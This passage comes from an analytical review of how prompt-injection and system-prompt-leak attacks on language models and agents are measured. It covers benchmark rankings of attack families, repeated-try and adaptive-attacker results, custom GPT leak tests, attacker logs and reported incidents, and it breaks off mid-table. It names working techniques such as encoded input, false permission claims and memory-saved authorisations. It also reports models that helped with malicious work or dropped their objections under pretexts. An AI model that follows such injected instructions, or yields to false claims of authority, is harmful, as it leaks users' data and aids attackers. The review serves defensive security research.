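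On five open models, plain requests without the password drew out one of the two secrets in 1% to 37% of scenarios, depending on the model. When the researchers wrapped the same requests in a fixed jailbreak template, they succeeded in 49% to 88%. The template did better on all five models than two kinds of computer-optimised attack, so a single well-chosen text can evidently outperform a more sophisticated method. However, this isn't strong evidence that fixed prompts beat adaptive ones, because the researchers optimised those attacks on one model and reused them on the rest.

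None of the four OpenAI models leaked anything in response to the template, but three of them became much less useful. GPT-4o gave the information to 83% of users who supplied the right password in a plain request, but to only 38% when the template surrounded the request. GPT-4o would have scored perfectly in both conditions on a test that measured only leaks.

### Which data came out, and how much

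A leak can also be partial. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested AI agents that carry out banking tasks with software tools. They added instructions to the material the agents read, telling the agents to email the customer's personal data to an attacker. They tested each of six models on 16 tasks and four versions of the injection, and counted an attack as successful if any sensitive item leaked.

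On most models, about 20% of attacks succeeded, but passwords leaked less often. When the injection asked only for the password, five of the six models never sent it. When it asked for the password and one other item, some models sent only the other item. In that test, only GPT-3.5 and Llama-4 disclosed passwords, GPT-3.5 in 3 of the 16 tasks and Llama-4 in 2. The injection that didn't ask for a password succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alizadeh and colleagues think that safety training has made models especially cautious about passwords. If so, tests that use a password as the secret will underestimate how easily a chatbot leaks an address or an account balance.

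The study also shows how a small list can make a defence look more effective than it is. With 16 tasks and four injections, repeating the user's request after each step cut the number of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 5 of 64 (7.8%) to zero. When the researchers expanded the list to 48 tasks, 7.3% of attacks succeeded with the same defence, compared with 11.4% without it. Chance may account for some of the rise from zero to 7.3%, since the Wilson interval for 0 of 64 extends to about 6%.

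The attacks probably also failed because the defence made the agent so bad at completing tasks that it seldom completed the attacker's either. With the defence, it completed only 25% of the original tasks when nobody was attacking it, down from 88%. On the longer list, it completed 79% of tasks, and the attacks began to succeed again.

Some researchers measure the amount of disclosure instead of setting a threshold. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeakBench, a benchmark with 50 system prompts and 200 attacks for each of three open models. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how much of the system prompt it revealed. Four defences that add text to the system prompt had average scores between 5.3 and 7.1. Two that replace its text with learned numerical inputs averaged between 1.1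 and 2.0, but they lowered the quality of ordinary answers. An average of 5.3 could mean that every attack revealed about half the prompt, or that about half the attacks revealed all of it and the rest revealed nothing.

Yang and colleagues also ran the attacks through DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, which flagged only 38.3% of them. They explain that the detector looks for text that diverts the model to another task, and many requests for a system prompt contain no such text. A filter's bypass rate on ordinary injections may therefore poorly predict how well it protects secrets.

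### Where the list comes from

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measure of how much the choice of prompts affects the results. The researchers collected 194,331 different attacks from a game with 947 players, and 10,935 of them succeeded. They retried all the successful ones on seven models and kept the 210 best. Those 210 scored an average of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the attacks released to the public averaged 0.18. Testing the same chatbots with the public list would therefore make them look about three times as secure.

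Some of that difference is luck, because an attack that happened to do well in the retest was more likely to make the list. But the choice of attacks affected the order of the models less than their scores. Bazinska and colleagues compared 34 models and found that the ranking stayed largely the same when they selected the attacks in other ways, although it changed most when they used weaker ones. They didn't rank attack families, so it's unclear whether that ranking would be as stable.

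They kept the strongest attacks private, partly so that developers couldn't tune their models to them. Public lists go out of date quickly. In a preliminary check for *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers sent five well-known kinds of direct request to eight recent models, with four different secrets, and none of the 160 attempts worked. If prompts like these represented a family of attacks in a current ranking, that family would come last, even if newer examples of it still worked.

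Models can still leak secrets even when familiar attack prompts fail. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an automated attacker extracted a secret from 296 of the 363 models in a public catalogue. Each of the 296 leaked at least once, but the figure doesn't show how many attempts each leak took.

The defence can also make it impossible to rank attack families. *AgentSecBench* (2026) distinguishes defences that only mark text as untrusted from those that remove the protected data before the model receives it. When a defence removes the data, every family scores zero, however well it would have worked otherwise.

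### The rankings compared

Five of these tests compare techniques. They differ in almost everything that affects the result.

| Test | What counts as success | Defence | Sample | Order, most successful first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AttackEval* | The prompt passes the filter | Rule-based filter | 25 prompts per family, no language model | Disguised input, split messages, flattery; role assignment last |
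| *Raccoon* | The reply reproduces over 80% of the system prompt | None, or a written defence | Best of 3 prompts per family, 197 system prompts, 7 models | Dictating how the reply begins; split messages near the bottom on most models |
| Sahu and colleagues | A judge finds any disclosure | Confidentiality instruction | 13 techniques, 29 to 46 system prompts, 7 models | Structured formats, log-like formats, altered characters, symbols |
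| Sam and colleagues | The reply contains a secret word for word | Rule in the system prompt | 500 scenarios, 12 models | Fixed template ahead of two optimised attacks on the open models |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Any sensitive item gets out | None | Banking tasks, GPT-4o | Message posing as the user, ahead of three other phrasings |

Some of the disagreements have simple explanations. Text with altered characters does well in *AttackEval* and poorly for Sahu and colleagues, but *AttackEval* altered the attacker's message, while Sahu and colleagues altered the chatbot's answer. An altered message can succeed without the model understanding anything, whereas an altered answer requires the model to write a long passage in an unusual form. Sahu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the judge could recognise the result.

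Split messages rank second in *AttackEval*, but in *Raccoon* they worked only on GPT-4. A filter that examines each part separately may find nothing wrong, but the model still has to put the parts together, and most 2023 models apparently couldn't. Current models are far more capable, so *Raccoon*'s low score for this family is probably out of date. Wang's high score doesn't show whether split messages work, because no model had to reassemble them.

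The tests agree most closely that attacks work poorly when they simply tell the chatbot to disregard earlier instructions. These attacks ranked eighth of ten in *AttackEval*, did worse in the banking study than a message posing as the user, and failed every time on the eight recent models. They also did badly against Gandalf's general chatbot. The exception was Gandalf's summariser, whose only task is to summarise the attacker's text. None of the five tests in the table includes a chatbot of that kind.

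## Tests in which the attacker adapts or tries again

Tests that use a fixed list of prompts usually try each prompt once. A real attacker who is refused can rewrite the message based on the reply, or send the same message again, since the model may answer differently the second time. Players in the public contests did both. Automated tests let researchers set the number of tries in advance and use the same attacker on every model, which makes it easier to measure how much persistence helps an attacker succeed. Most of these tests study indirect injection against AI agents.

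### From one try to many

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p* and that the tries are independent. All *k* tries then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 10% chance of working at least once in ten tries, and a 63% chance in 100. A low success rate per try is therefore weak protection against someone who can keep trying.

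Measured rates are often well below what this formula gives. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen and an automated attacker planted instructions for it to find. The model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and had no added safeguards. The attacker succeeded on 17.8% of single tries. With 200 tries at each scenario, it succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, whereas the formula gives practically 100%.

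The formula fails here because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. All the 200-try rates in this test are multiples of one fourteenth, and Anthropic later describes a set of 14 scenarios, so 78.6% is almost certainly 11 of 14. If the attack never works in three scenarios and works 22.7% of the time in the other 11, the average for a single try is 17.8%. Within 200 tries it succeeds in 11 of the 14 scenarios, as reported, and further tries would not raise that rate.

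If *pₛ* is the chance of success in scenario *s*, and there are *S* scenarios, the expected result is

rate within *k* tries = (1 ÷ *S*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *pₛ*)ᵏ]

For more than one try, this is always lower than the value the simple formula gives for the average *p*, unless every scenario is equally hard, because most of the extra tries in an easy scenario only repeat a success.

The gap varies widely. The first two rows below come from *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, The Decoder's news report on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The other rows come from Anthropic's system cards.

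| Model and test | Success per try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 7% |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14% |

Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each faced 2,800 tries across the same number of scenarios. Attacks succeeded five times against Opus 5, always in the same scenario, and twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Opus 5 therefore has the higher attack success rate per try but the lower rate per scenario. Anthropic considers the difference in rates per try indistinguishable from noise. The formula's good fit for Fable 5.1 may also be luck, since it rests on two successful attacks.

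The Opus 4.5 figures are useful for illustrating the formula but less reliable as a description of the model. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gives Opus 4.5 a rate of only 16.5% within 100 tries on what appears to be the same benchmark. Gray Swan had corrected grading errors by then, and the newer figure covers only indirect injection. Either change could explain much of the drop from 63%.

The formula can also give too low a figure, because an adaptive attacker learns. Someone whose first message has almost no chance may find a working approach on the fiftieth try and succeed with nearly every message after that. The success rate of the first try then greatly understates the danger. An average over all 200 tries doesn't separate the search for a working attack from its reuse.

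### A better attacker

The US government's 2025 evaluation of agent hijacking, its term for indirect injection that makes an agent act for the attacker, found that adaptation and repetition both mattered. The tests were run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than the previous version did, but the success rate rose sharply when the testers developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model. Testing with only the old attacks would have greatly overstated the model's security against an attacker who adapts to it.

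Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers. If every try had an independent 57% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 82% after two tries and 99% after six. If the testers made more than two tries, the 80% figure is another sign that some attacks nearly always work while others nearly always fail.

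Anthropic's computer-use test shows how much results can depend on the attacker. It used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, training and human advice. The original version never succeeded against Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, even within 200 tries. Anthropic then obtained a stronger version from Gray Swan, because a test that every good model passes can't track progress. The stronger version succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against both models. Since the models were the same in both tests, neither 0% nor 78.6% is a meaningful measure of them without a description of the attacker.

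*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that defences with low published attack success rates did much worse against adaptive attackers. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed lists of attacks give a false sense of security.

### Anthropic's figures for autumn 2026

The card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives results with and without added safeguards. In coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes, which inspect what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second classifier also blocks actions that look dangerous. Each cell below gives the share of tries that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. Both models used extended thinking.

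| Test | Scenarios × tries | Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 40 × 200 | 9.3% (31) | 2.1% (18) | 2.7% (27) | 0.4% (11) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 × 200 | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) | 0.18% (1) | 0.18% (1) |
| Browser | 110 × 10 | 2.6% (10) | 0% (0) | 2.1% (7) | 0% (0) |

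Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the attacker's success rate per try against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. An attacker with one try would succeed about a fifth as often as before, but one with 200 tries would eventually succeed with or without the probes. A company that published only one of these figures would mislead readers, because the rate per try alone makes the probes look like a solution and the scenario count alone makes them look useless.

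The stronger attacker also reversed the order of the two models. The older version of the attacker succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against the other model, while the newer version succeeded less often against it. Both versions had trained on the same 40 scenarios, so a change of scenarios can't explain the reversal.

Much of Fable 5.1's attack success rate in coding comes from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for requests related to hacking and passes them to this older model. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which implies that nearly 90% of the diverted requests ended in a successful attack.

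A guardrail against hacking may therefore have made prompt injection easier, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. But the comparison doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted attacks. The classifier didn't divert requests at random, and the diverted ones may have contained the more effective injections, like the detected emails in Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest.

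The zeros in the browser test are less conclusive than they look. The attacks were strong, but Anthropic generated them by testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them on the newer models. For Fable 5.1 with its safeguards, the test was closer to trying a fixed list of attacks than to facing an attacker who studies the defence. Even for attacks of this kind, the Wilson interval for 0 of 110 scenarios extends to 3.4%.

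The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a similar earlier test, in which no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. That result applies to Opus 5 running in Anthropic's own software. In the later test, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios when Anthropic turned the safeguards off.

Some added safeguards also work much better than others. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic used an attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. It succeeded on 8.0% of tries against Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A company that says only that it tested a model "with safeguards" could mean either set.

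### Attacks borrowed from other models

The Fable 5.1 card also includes an outside benchmark, which Gray Swan built with several model developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the NIST centre behind the 2025 hijacking evaluation. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public contests. NIST reports that one of those contests drew more than 250,000 attempts from over 400 people, and that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 target models.

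On this benchmark, attacks against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one try and 1.0% within 15 tries. The figures for Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. Within 15 tries, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's blocking classifiers but without its injection-specific protections. Anthropic understands that the other models were tested in their public versions, which may or may not include extra protection.

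Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that the contest players hadn't attacked. Otherwise, the models in the contests would look worse because people had tailored attacks to them. The benchmark therefore measures how well attacks developed on other models transfer, and someone who developed attacks against Fable 5.1 directly could well achieve a success rate above 1.0%.

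The rates also change when Gray Swan updates its list. The rate for Opus 5 within 15 tries rose from 2.0% in The Decoder's report to 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 card. Between the two reports, the published comparison gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The later test also let Anthropic's classifiers pass requests to older models, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

Anthropic's later releases seem to continue the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes progress in the small model Haiku 5.5. The November card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on prompt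 injection, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Few of these figures are leak rates

The goals in Gray Swan's benchmark include stealing private data, destroying data, compromising systems and making unauthorised payments. Anthropic gives one rate for all of these goals, so two models could have the same overall rate even if one was worse at protecting records but better at refusing payments. Anthropic does divide the results by type of work. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 tries, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in other tool use.

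The coding, computer-use and browser tests also count an attack as successful when the agent follows the planted instruction, whether or not that instruction is to leak protected data, so none of the rates in the table above is a leak rate.

Anthropic used to report results for direct injection as well, but the Opus 4.6 card covers only attacks by third parties. Its figures therefore also don't measure the risk that a shop's customers will talk its chatbot into revealing a discount code.

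Willison (2026) describes an informal test that did concern secrets. An assistant running on Opus 4.6 was instructed not to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email, and 6,000 attempts to extract its secret failed. Attacks on the same model succeeded in most of Anthropic's computer-use scenarios. The attackers, tasks and goals were all different, so the results don't conflict, but they show that a general injection rate is a poor predictor of a leak rate. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

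### OpenAI, Google and the outside tests

Other developers have published much less. The news site VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in mid-2026. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 had one score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and no results for repeated tries. Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models had no injection results at all. Meta reported a benchmark of 97 agent tasks, also without repeated tries. Willison notes that OpenAI's next card, for GPT-5.6, has a short section on injection.

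A company that publishes little may still have a secure model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from a security vendor, covers 22 models, including newer ones from OpenAI and Google. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic office work, and used software to insert attacks modelled on ones that its own researchers had discovered. An agent might, for instance, have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. These are some of the results:

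| Model | Attack success rate | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The average across the original 21 models, which don't include Gemini 4 Carbon, was 34.9%. Google's models did best on this benchmark, while Anthropic's did best on Gray Swan's. The benchmarks cover different model versions and use different tasks and attacks, so neither order is a general ranking of the companies.

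The order near the top is uncertain even within FrontierBreach, because the intervals for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models overlap. The true uncertainty may be larger than those intervals show. All the published rates are consistent with 210 results per model, and the leaderboard is labelled "k=5", so PromptArmor may have run 42 test cases five times each. The published intervals are about as wide as 210 independent results would give, but runs of the same case tend to end the same way. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the 210 runs would be equivalent to only 70 independent ones, and the interval for Claude Fable 5.2 would be about ±7 points.

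The label could also mean that an attack counted as successful if any of five tries worked. If the tries were independent, a 10% rate would then mean that an attacker with only one try would succeed about 2% of the time.

PromptArmor sells security services and advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models more often than the attacks in other benchmarks do. It has a commercial reason to select attacks that work, though a developer testing its own model has the opposite incentive. The leaderboard also combines data theft with ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems, so its percentages aren't leak rates either.

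When two models get different scores, researchers want to know which difference between the tests or the models caused it. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents a method from a study of 14 models that combines an adaptive attacker with changing one variable at a time. These are hard to combine because if the attacker rewrites its text for each model, the attack changes along with the model. Researchers can instead hold the attacker's method and number of tries constant, but then a model may score well only because that attacker was bad at finding its weaknesses.

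### How much persistence is realistic

Defenders have good reasons not to rely on adaptive tests alone. These tests cost more to run. Anthropic's coding test requires 8,000 runs for each combination of model and safeguards, while *AttackEval*'s whole list has 250 prompts. Adaptive tests are also hard to repeat, because other researchers can't recreate a group of contest players or a private attacking program that its makers keep improving.

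The result also depends on the attacker's skill and budget. In an extreme case, Opus 5's rate was 2.7% with one version of Shade and 91% with the next. This matters more for low rates than for high ones. A successful attack proves that the defence has a weakness, whoever found it, but if every attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker may be weak.

Gray Swan trains the attacker in its coding test on earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the latest ones. This makes the comparison more consistent, but it probably makes the newest model look more resistant than it is, because the attacker has never trained against it.

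Defenders mainly object that the tests give attackers unrealistic advantages. Anthropic calls its own assumptions "deliberately permissive", because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many tries at each. In real use, attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and every failed attempt raises the chance that someone notices. Anthropic had similarly said of Opus 4.6 that it expected attacks to succeed less often in real use than in its tests.

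This is a strong argument for a company's internal agent, which an outsider may be able to reach only by email, without seeing its responses. It is weaker for a guarded chatbot on a public website, where attackers can talk to the target itself, read each reply and start again in a new session. The operator can limit them by capping messages or suspending accounts. If an attack works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, a cap of ten tries limits the chance of at least one success to about 10%, compared with 87% for 200 tries. The cap is less effective against someone who can open new accounts.

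Attackers who use indirect injection can also reach many victims instead of attacking one victim many times. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each copy is read by an agent and has a 0.1% chance of success, the mailing would compromise one agent on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

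## Tests and records of chatbots in public use

*Raccoon* took its system prompts from real custom chatbots but ran them on models the researchers set up themselves. In a few studies, researchers attacked chatbots in public use. Other evidence from outside the laboratory comes from logs of attackers' prompts and reports of individual leaks.

### Custom GPTs

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that somebody has set up with its own system prompt, and sometimes with files and extra tools. OpenAI lists these chatbots in a public store. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, used one plain request to ask the top-ranked GPTs in eight categories for their system prompts, and 77 of the 96 GPTs (80%) revealed them. A second plain request got details of all 40 custom tools and all 24 files that the researchers asked about.

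The 80% figure is weak evidence about guardrails, because many builders may never have tried to keep their prompts secret. Wu and colleagues call the other 19 GPTs "protected", meaning only that they resisted the plain request. At least some of the system prompts did contain protective instructions, since the researchers modelled their own defence on those instructions.

The researchers then tried 12 other techniques on the 19 resistant GPTs. In a separate experiment, they used the same techniques to try to get GPTs to misuse their tools by making a violent image, listing the system's files or summarising an erotic story. These misuses broke OpenAI's rules but didn't reveal the builder's instructions or a user's data, so only the first column below counts leaks. The second column covers 91 combinations of a GPT and a tool that had resisted a plain request. The counts are calculated from the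 paper's percentages.

| Technique | System prompt leaked (of 19) | Tool misused (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Many invented examples of the chatbot complying | 16 (84%) | 41 (45%) |
| Disguised input: encoded message | 12 (63%) | 69 (76%) |
| Request for a structured answer | 5 (26%) | 67 (74%) |
| Several languages or roundabout wording | 5 (26%) | 57 (63%) |
| False signal that the task is over | 4 (21%) | 43 (47%) |
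| Disguised input: altered characters | 4 (21%) | 36 (40%) |
| Fiction and role play | 4 (21%) | 28 (31%) |
| Text based on a computer-optimised attack | 2 (11%) | 16 (18%) |
| Innocent pretext | 2 (11%) | 5 (5%) |
| Instruction to disregard earlier instructions | 0 | 15 (16%) |
| Unrestricted persona | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation of another AI | 0 | 0 |

With 19 GPTs, one more leak raises a technique's success rate by about five percentage points. The Wilson interval runs from 62% to 94% for the top technique and from 41% to 81% for the second, so their order is uncertain. The order of the next seven means very little. A technique that never worked could still have a true success rate of up to 17%.

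The ranking of attack techniques also depends on which outcome is measured. Asking for a structured answer led to tool misuse in 74% of cases but to a leak in 26%. The most effective technique for causing leaks ranked fifth for tool misuse. A test of tool misuse is therefore a poor guide to which attacks extract protected data.

It isn't entirely clear how many tries each attack got in these figures. For tool misuse, Wu and colleagues tried three times and counted a success if any try worked. Elsewhere in the paper, they say they reported only results that were consistent across runs, a rule that would give lower rates.

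Indirect attacks on the tools succeeded 92% of the time when the instructions were in another application and 95% when they were in an uploaded file. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that these attacks far outperform direct ones rests on an unfair comparison. They tried the indirect attacks on all 153 combinations of GPT and tool, including the 62 for which a plain request had already worked. If those 62 are added back to the direct results, a plain request followed by an encoded message would have succeeded on 131 of the 153, or 86%. The researchers also told the GPTs to follow the instructions in the application or file. The victim of an indirect attack more often asks only for a summary, which gives the chatbot less reason to follow the document's instructions.

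To test a defence, Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the GPTs (apparently 27) and added protective text to their system prompts. Even under the most effective attack, leaks of the system prompt fell from 96% to zero. However, the protective text listed common kinds of attack from the same collection as the test attacks, so other attacks may still cause leaks. The researchers left for later work the question of how the added text affects the chatbots' usefulness.

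### A test on ChatGPT

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, tested indirect injection on ChatGPT in Korean. In each trial, they asked the chatbot to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction. Their new technique, which misrepresents the earlier text to the model, succeeded in 121 of 168 trials (72%). A false signal that the task was over succeeded in 4 of 136 trials (3%).

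The Wilson intervals, 65% to 78% and 1% to 7%, are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference. But the trials varied little except in part of the page's address, so they measure how reliably two particular texts worked on one request. Other examples of the same techniques could succeed much more or less often. The new technique also requires the attacker to predict roughly what the user will ask.

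Both figures measure how often ChatGPT carried out the planted instruction, not how often it leaked data. Yang and colleagues demonstrated a leak separately, on ChatGPT 5.2 rather than the 5.3 version used in the trials. In that demonstration, an invented user's birthday reached a server they controlled. They gave no success rate for it, and the 72% can't be used as one because a leak required further steps that could each fail.

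Rates for public products also go out of date without notice. A laboratory can often rerun its test on the same model, but someone testing a public product gets whatever version and filters the company is using that day. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini that worked much less often in August 2026 than in June. Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, couldn't tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both.

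### What attackers typed

Unlike product tests, in which researchers choose the techniques, prompt logs record the techniques attackers chose. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published an analysis of recovered logs in August 2026. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake. The sample therefore leans towards careless attackers, and towards programming work because the logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

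Cisco Talos found that attackers usually claimed to have permission, often by saying that they owned the equipment. Others said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws. Some split a risky task across several sessions, saved a general authorisation in the model's memory or described the work in neutral terms. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding. In *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, Larsen reports that Google's threat-intelligence group also found attackers posing as students in a hacking contest.

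Most of these attackers were not seeking data held by a chatbot. One wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another built a bulk-mail system to check which of tens of millions of addresses still worked. A French-speaking operator scanned 9,180 servers for a known flaw and collected passwords and source code from 54 targets. Others wanted free access to live surveillance cameras, or a chatbot that would cheat people out of cryptocurrency.

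In all these cases, the attacker wanted the model's help, and any stolen data came from someone else's computers. These attacks are closer to jailbreaking than to extracting a secret from a guarded chatbot. They show that claiming to have permission can get a model to do security work, a field where honest professionals make the same claim every day, but not how often the claim would get a chatbot to reveal a password in its system prompt.

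Cisco Talos concludes that the guardrails gave little protection, yet its report describes several refusals. One model would not test a company's systems without proof of authorisation. Another refused to help probe an app, and the attacker switched to a model without safety training. The model that helped build the traffic-flooding tool began to object only after it had delivered a working version. In the bulk-mail case, the model called the plan close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the operator claimed the recipients were former users of his own site.

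Logs like these record failures as well as successes, so researchers could in principle calculate a success rate for each technique. Cisco Talos doesn't give the totals, and it would be hard to decide what to count. In one operation, the model took more than 4,200 actions in two sessions, so a rate per action would differ greatly from a rate per session. People whom a model refused at the start may also have left fewer files to find, which would make the success rate in the surviving logs too high.

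Some of the claims of permission were probably true. One user gave the model the list of systems that a real bug-bounty programme allowed people to test, and Cisco Talos believes this user was a legitimate researcher. When a model helps such a user, no guardrail has failed. To calculate a success rate, researchers would first have to find out who was lying, and they often can't tell from the logs.

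### Leaks without a denominator

Adversa AI found that xAI's chatbot Grok could leak a user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the current conversation. The user only had to ask Grok to summarize a hostile web page. Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The report doesn't show that anyone used the leak against a real user, and it gives no success rate for Adversa AI's own attempts.

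*CoSnitch* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Personal that let an attacker steal data after the user clicked one link. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, but this is only mildly reassuring because the company also says the theft would have raised no obvious alarm.

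In June 2026, The Next Web reported a separate flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis had also demonstrated the flaw, and Microsoft has since fixed it. Microsoft rated it critical, while a standard scoring system rated it medium, at 6.5 out of 10. Neither rating measures how often an attack would succeed.

We can't calculate a leak rate from reported leaks without knowing the number of attempts. One leak is a rate of 10% if there were ten attempts and 0.0001% if there were a million, but the incident report would read the same in both cases. The number of leaks is also uncertain, since some victims don't notice them and some companies don't publish them. Differences in scrutiny also make it hard to compare products by their number of incidents. By August 2026, Varonis had found three Copilot flaws that year, which could mean that Copilot was unusually weak or that Varonis had examined it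 unusually closely.

Incident databases can make a demonstration look like an attack. *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the Grok case as directly linked to harm and lists passwords among the stolen data. Adversa AI describes only its own demonstration and does not list passwords among the leaked data. Another OECD entry, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), lists 365 Copilot as affected by the August flaw, although Varonis places the flaw in Copilot Personal. Counting these entries as thefts would give two thefts, though neither case has a known victim.

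The companies that run the chatbots could do better because they have records of all the traffic, but they can count only the attacks they recognise. In the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, every submission was an attack, and the detectors missed about half of them. In ordinary traffic, a company would also have to separate attacks from innocent messages that look like them.

### Attackers' choices and researchers' lists

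The most common technique in the Talos logs, claiming to have permission, is missing from some of the tests. Wu and colleagues took their techniques from published research and, when two papers described similar ones, used the one from the more cited paper. Their list includes two kinds of disguised input but no plain claim of permission. *AttackEval* has separate families for flattery, distress and threats, but none for claims of authority. A chatbot could do well on either list and still give in to someone who says "I'm allowed to do this". Other tests, including Gandalf and the one by Liu and colleagues, cover such claims.

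Two of the other techniques in the logs don't fit a list of single prompts. In the first, attackers split the work across sessions and files, whereas *AttackEval* splits one message into parts. In the second, they save an authorisation in memory, where it affects every later conversation. A test that starts each attack in a fresh chat can't measure this effect. Wu and colleagues turned memory off and opened a new chat for every attempt, which kept the trials from influencing one another but also ruled out attacks that rely on memory.

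Attackers in the logs may have used simple techniques partly because those techniques worked. An attacker who gets help by claiming permission has no reason to try anything more elaborate, but might try it against a stricter chatbot. People who want a secret may also behave differently from people who want code. In Immersive's contest, for example, the most common technique was asking for a hint.

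Published incidents are biased the other way, because security companies have more reason to publicise a new technique than a familiar one. Adversa AI's attack on Grok used an elaborate form of disguised input, a kind of technique Cisco Talos didn't find in its logs. Neither source can show how common each technique is among people trying to extract protected data. Measuring that would require logs from the companies that run guarded chatbots, including failed attempts.

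## Why some attack families succeed more often

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why some attack families succeed more often than others. These explanations concern different guardrails, so several could be true at once. A ranking of attack families could also mostly reflect how the researchers built the test.

| Explanation | Guardrail concerned | Prediction | Tested by changing one factor? |
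|---|---|---|---|
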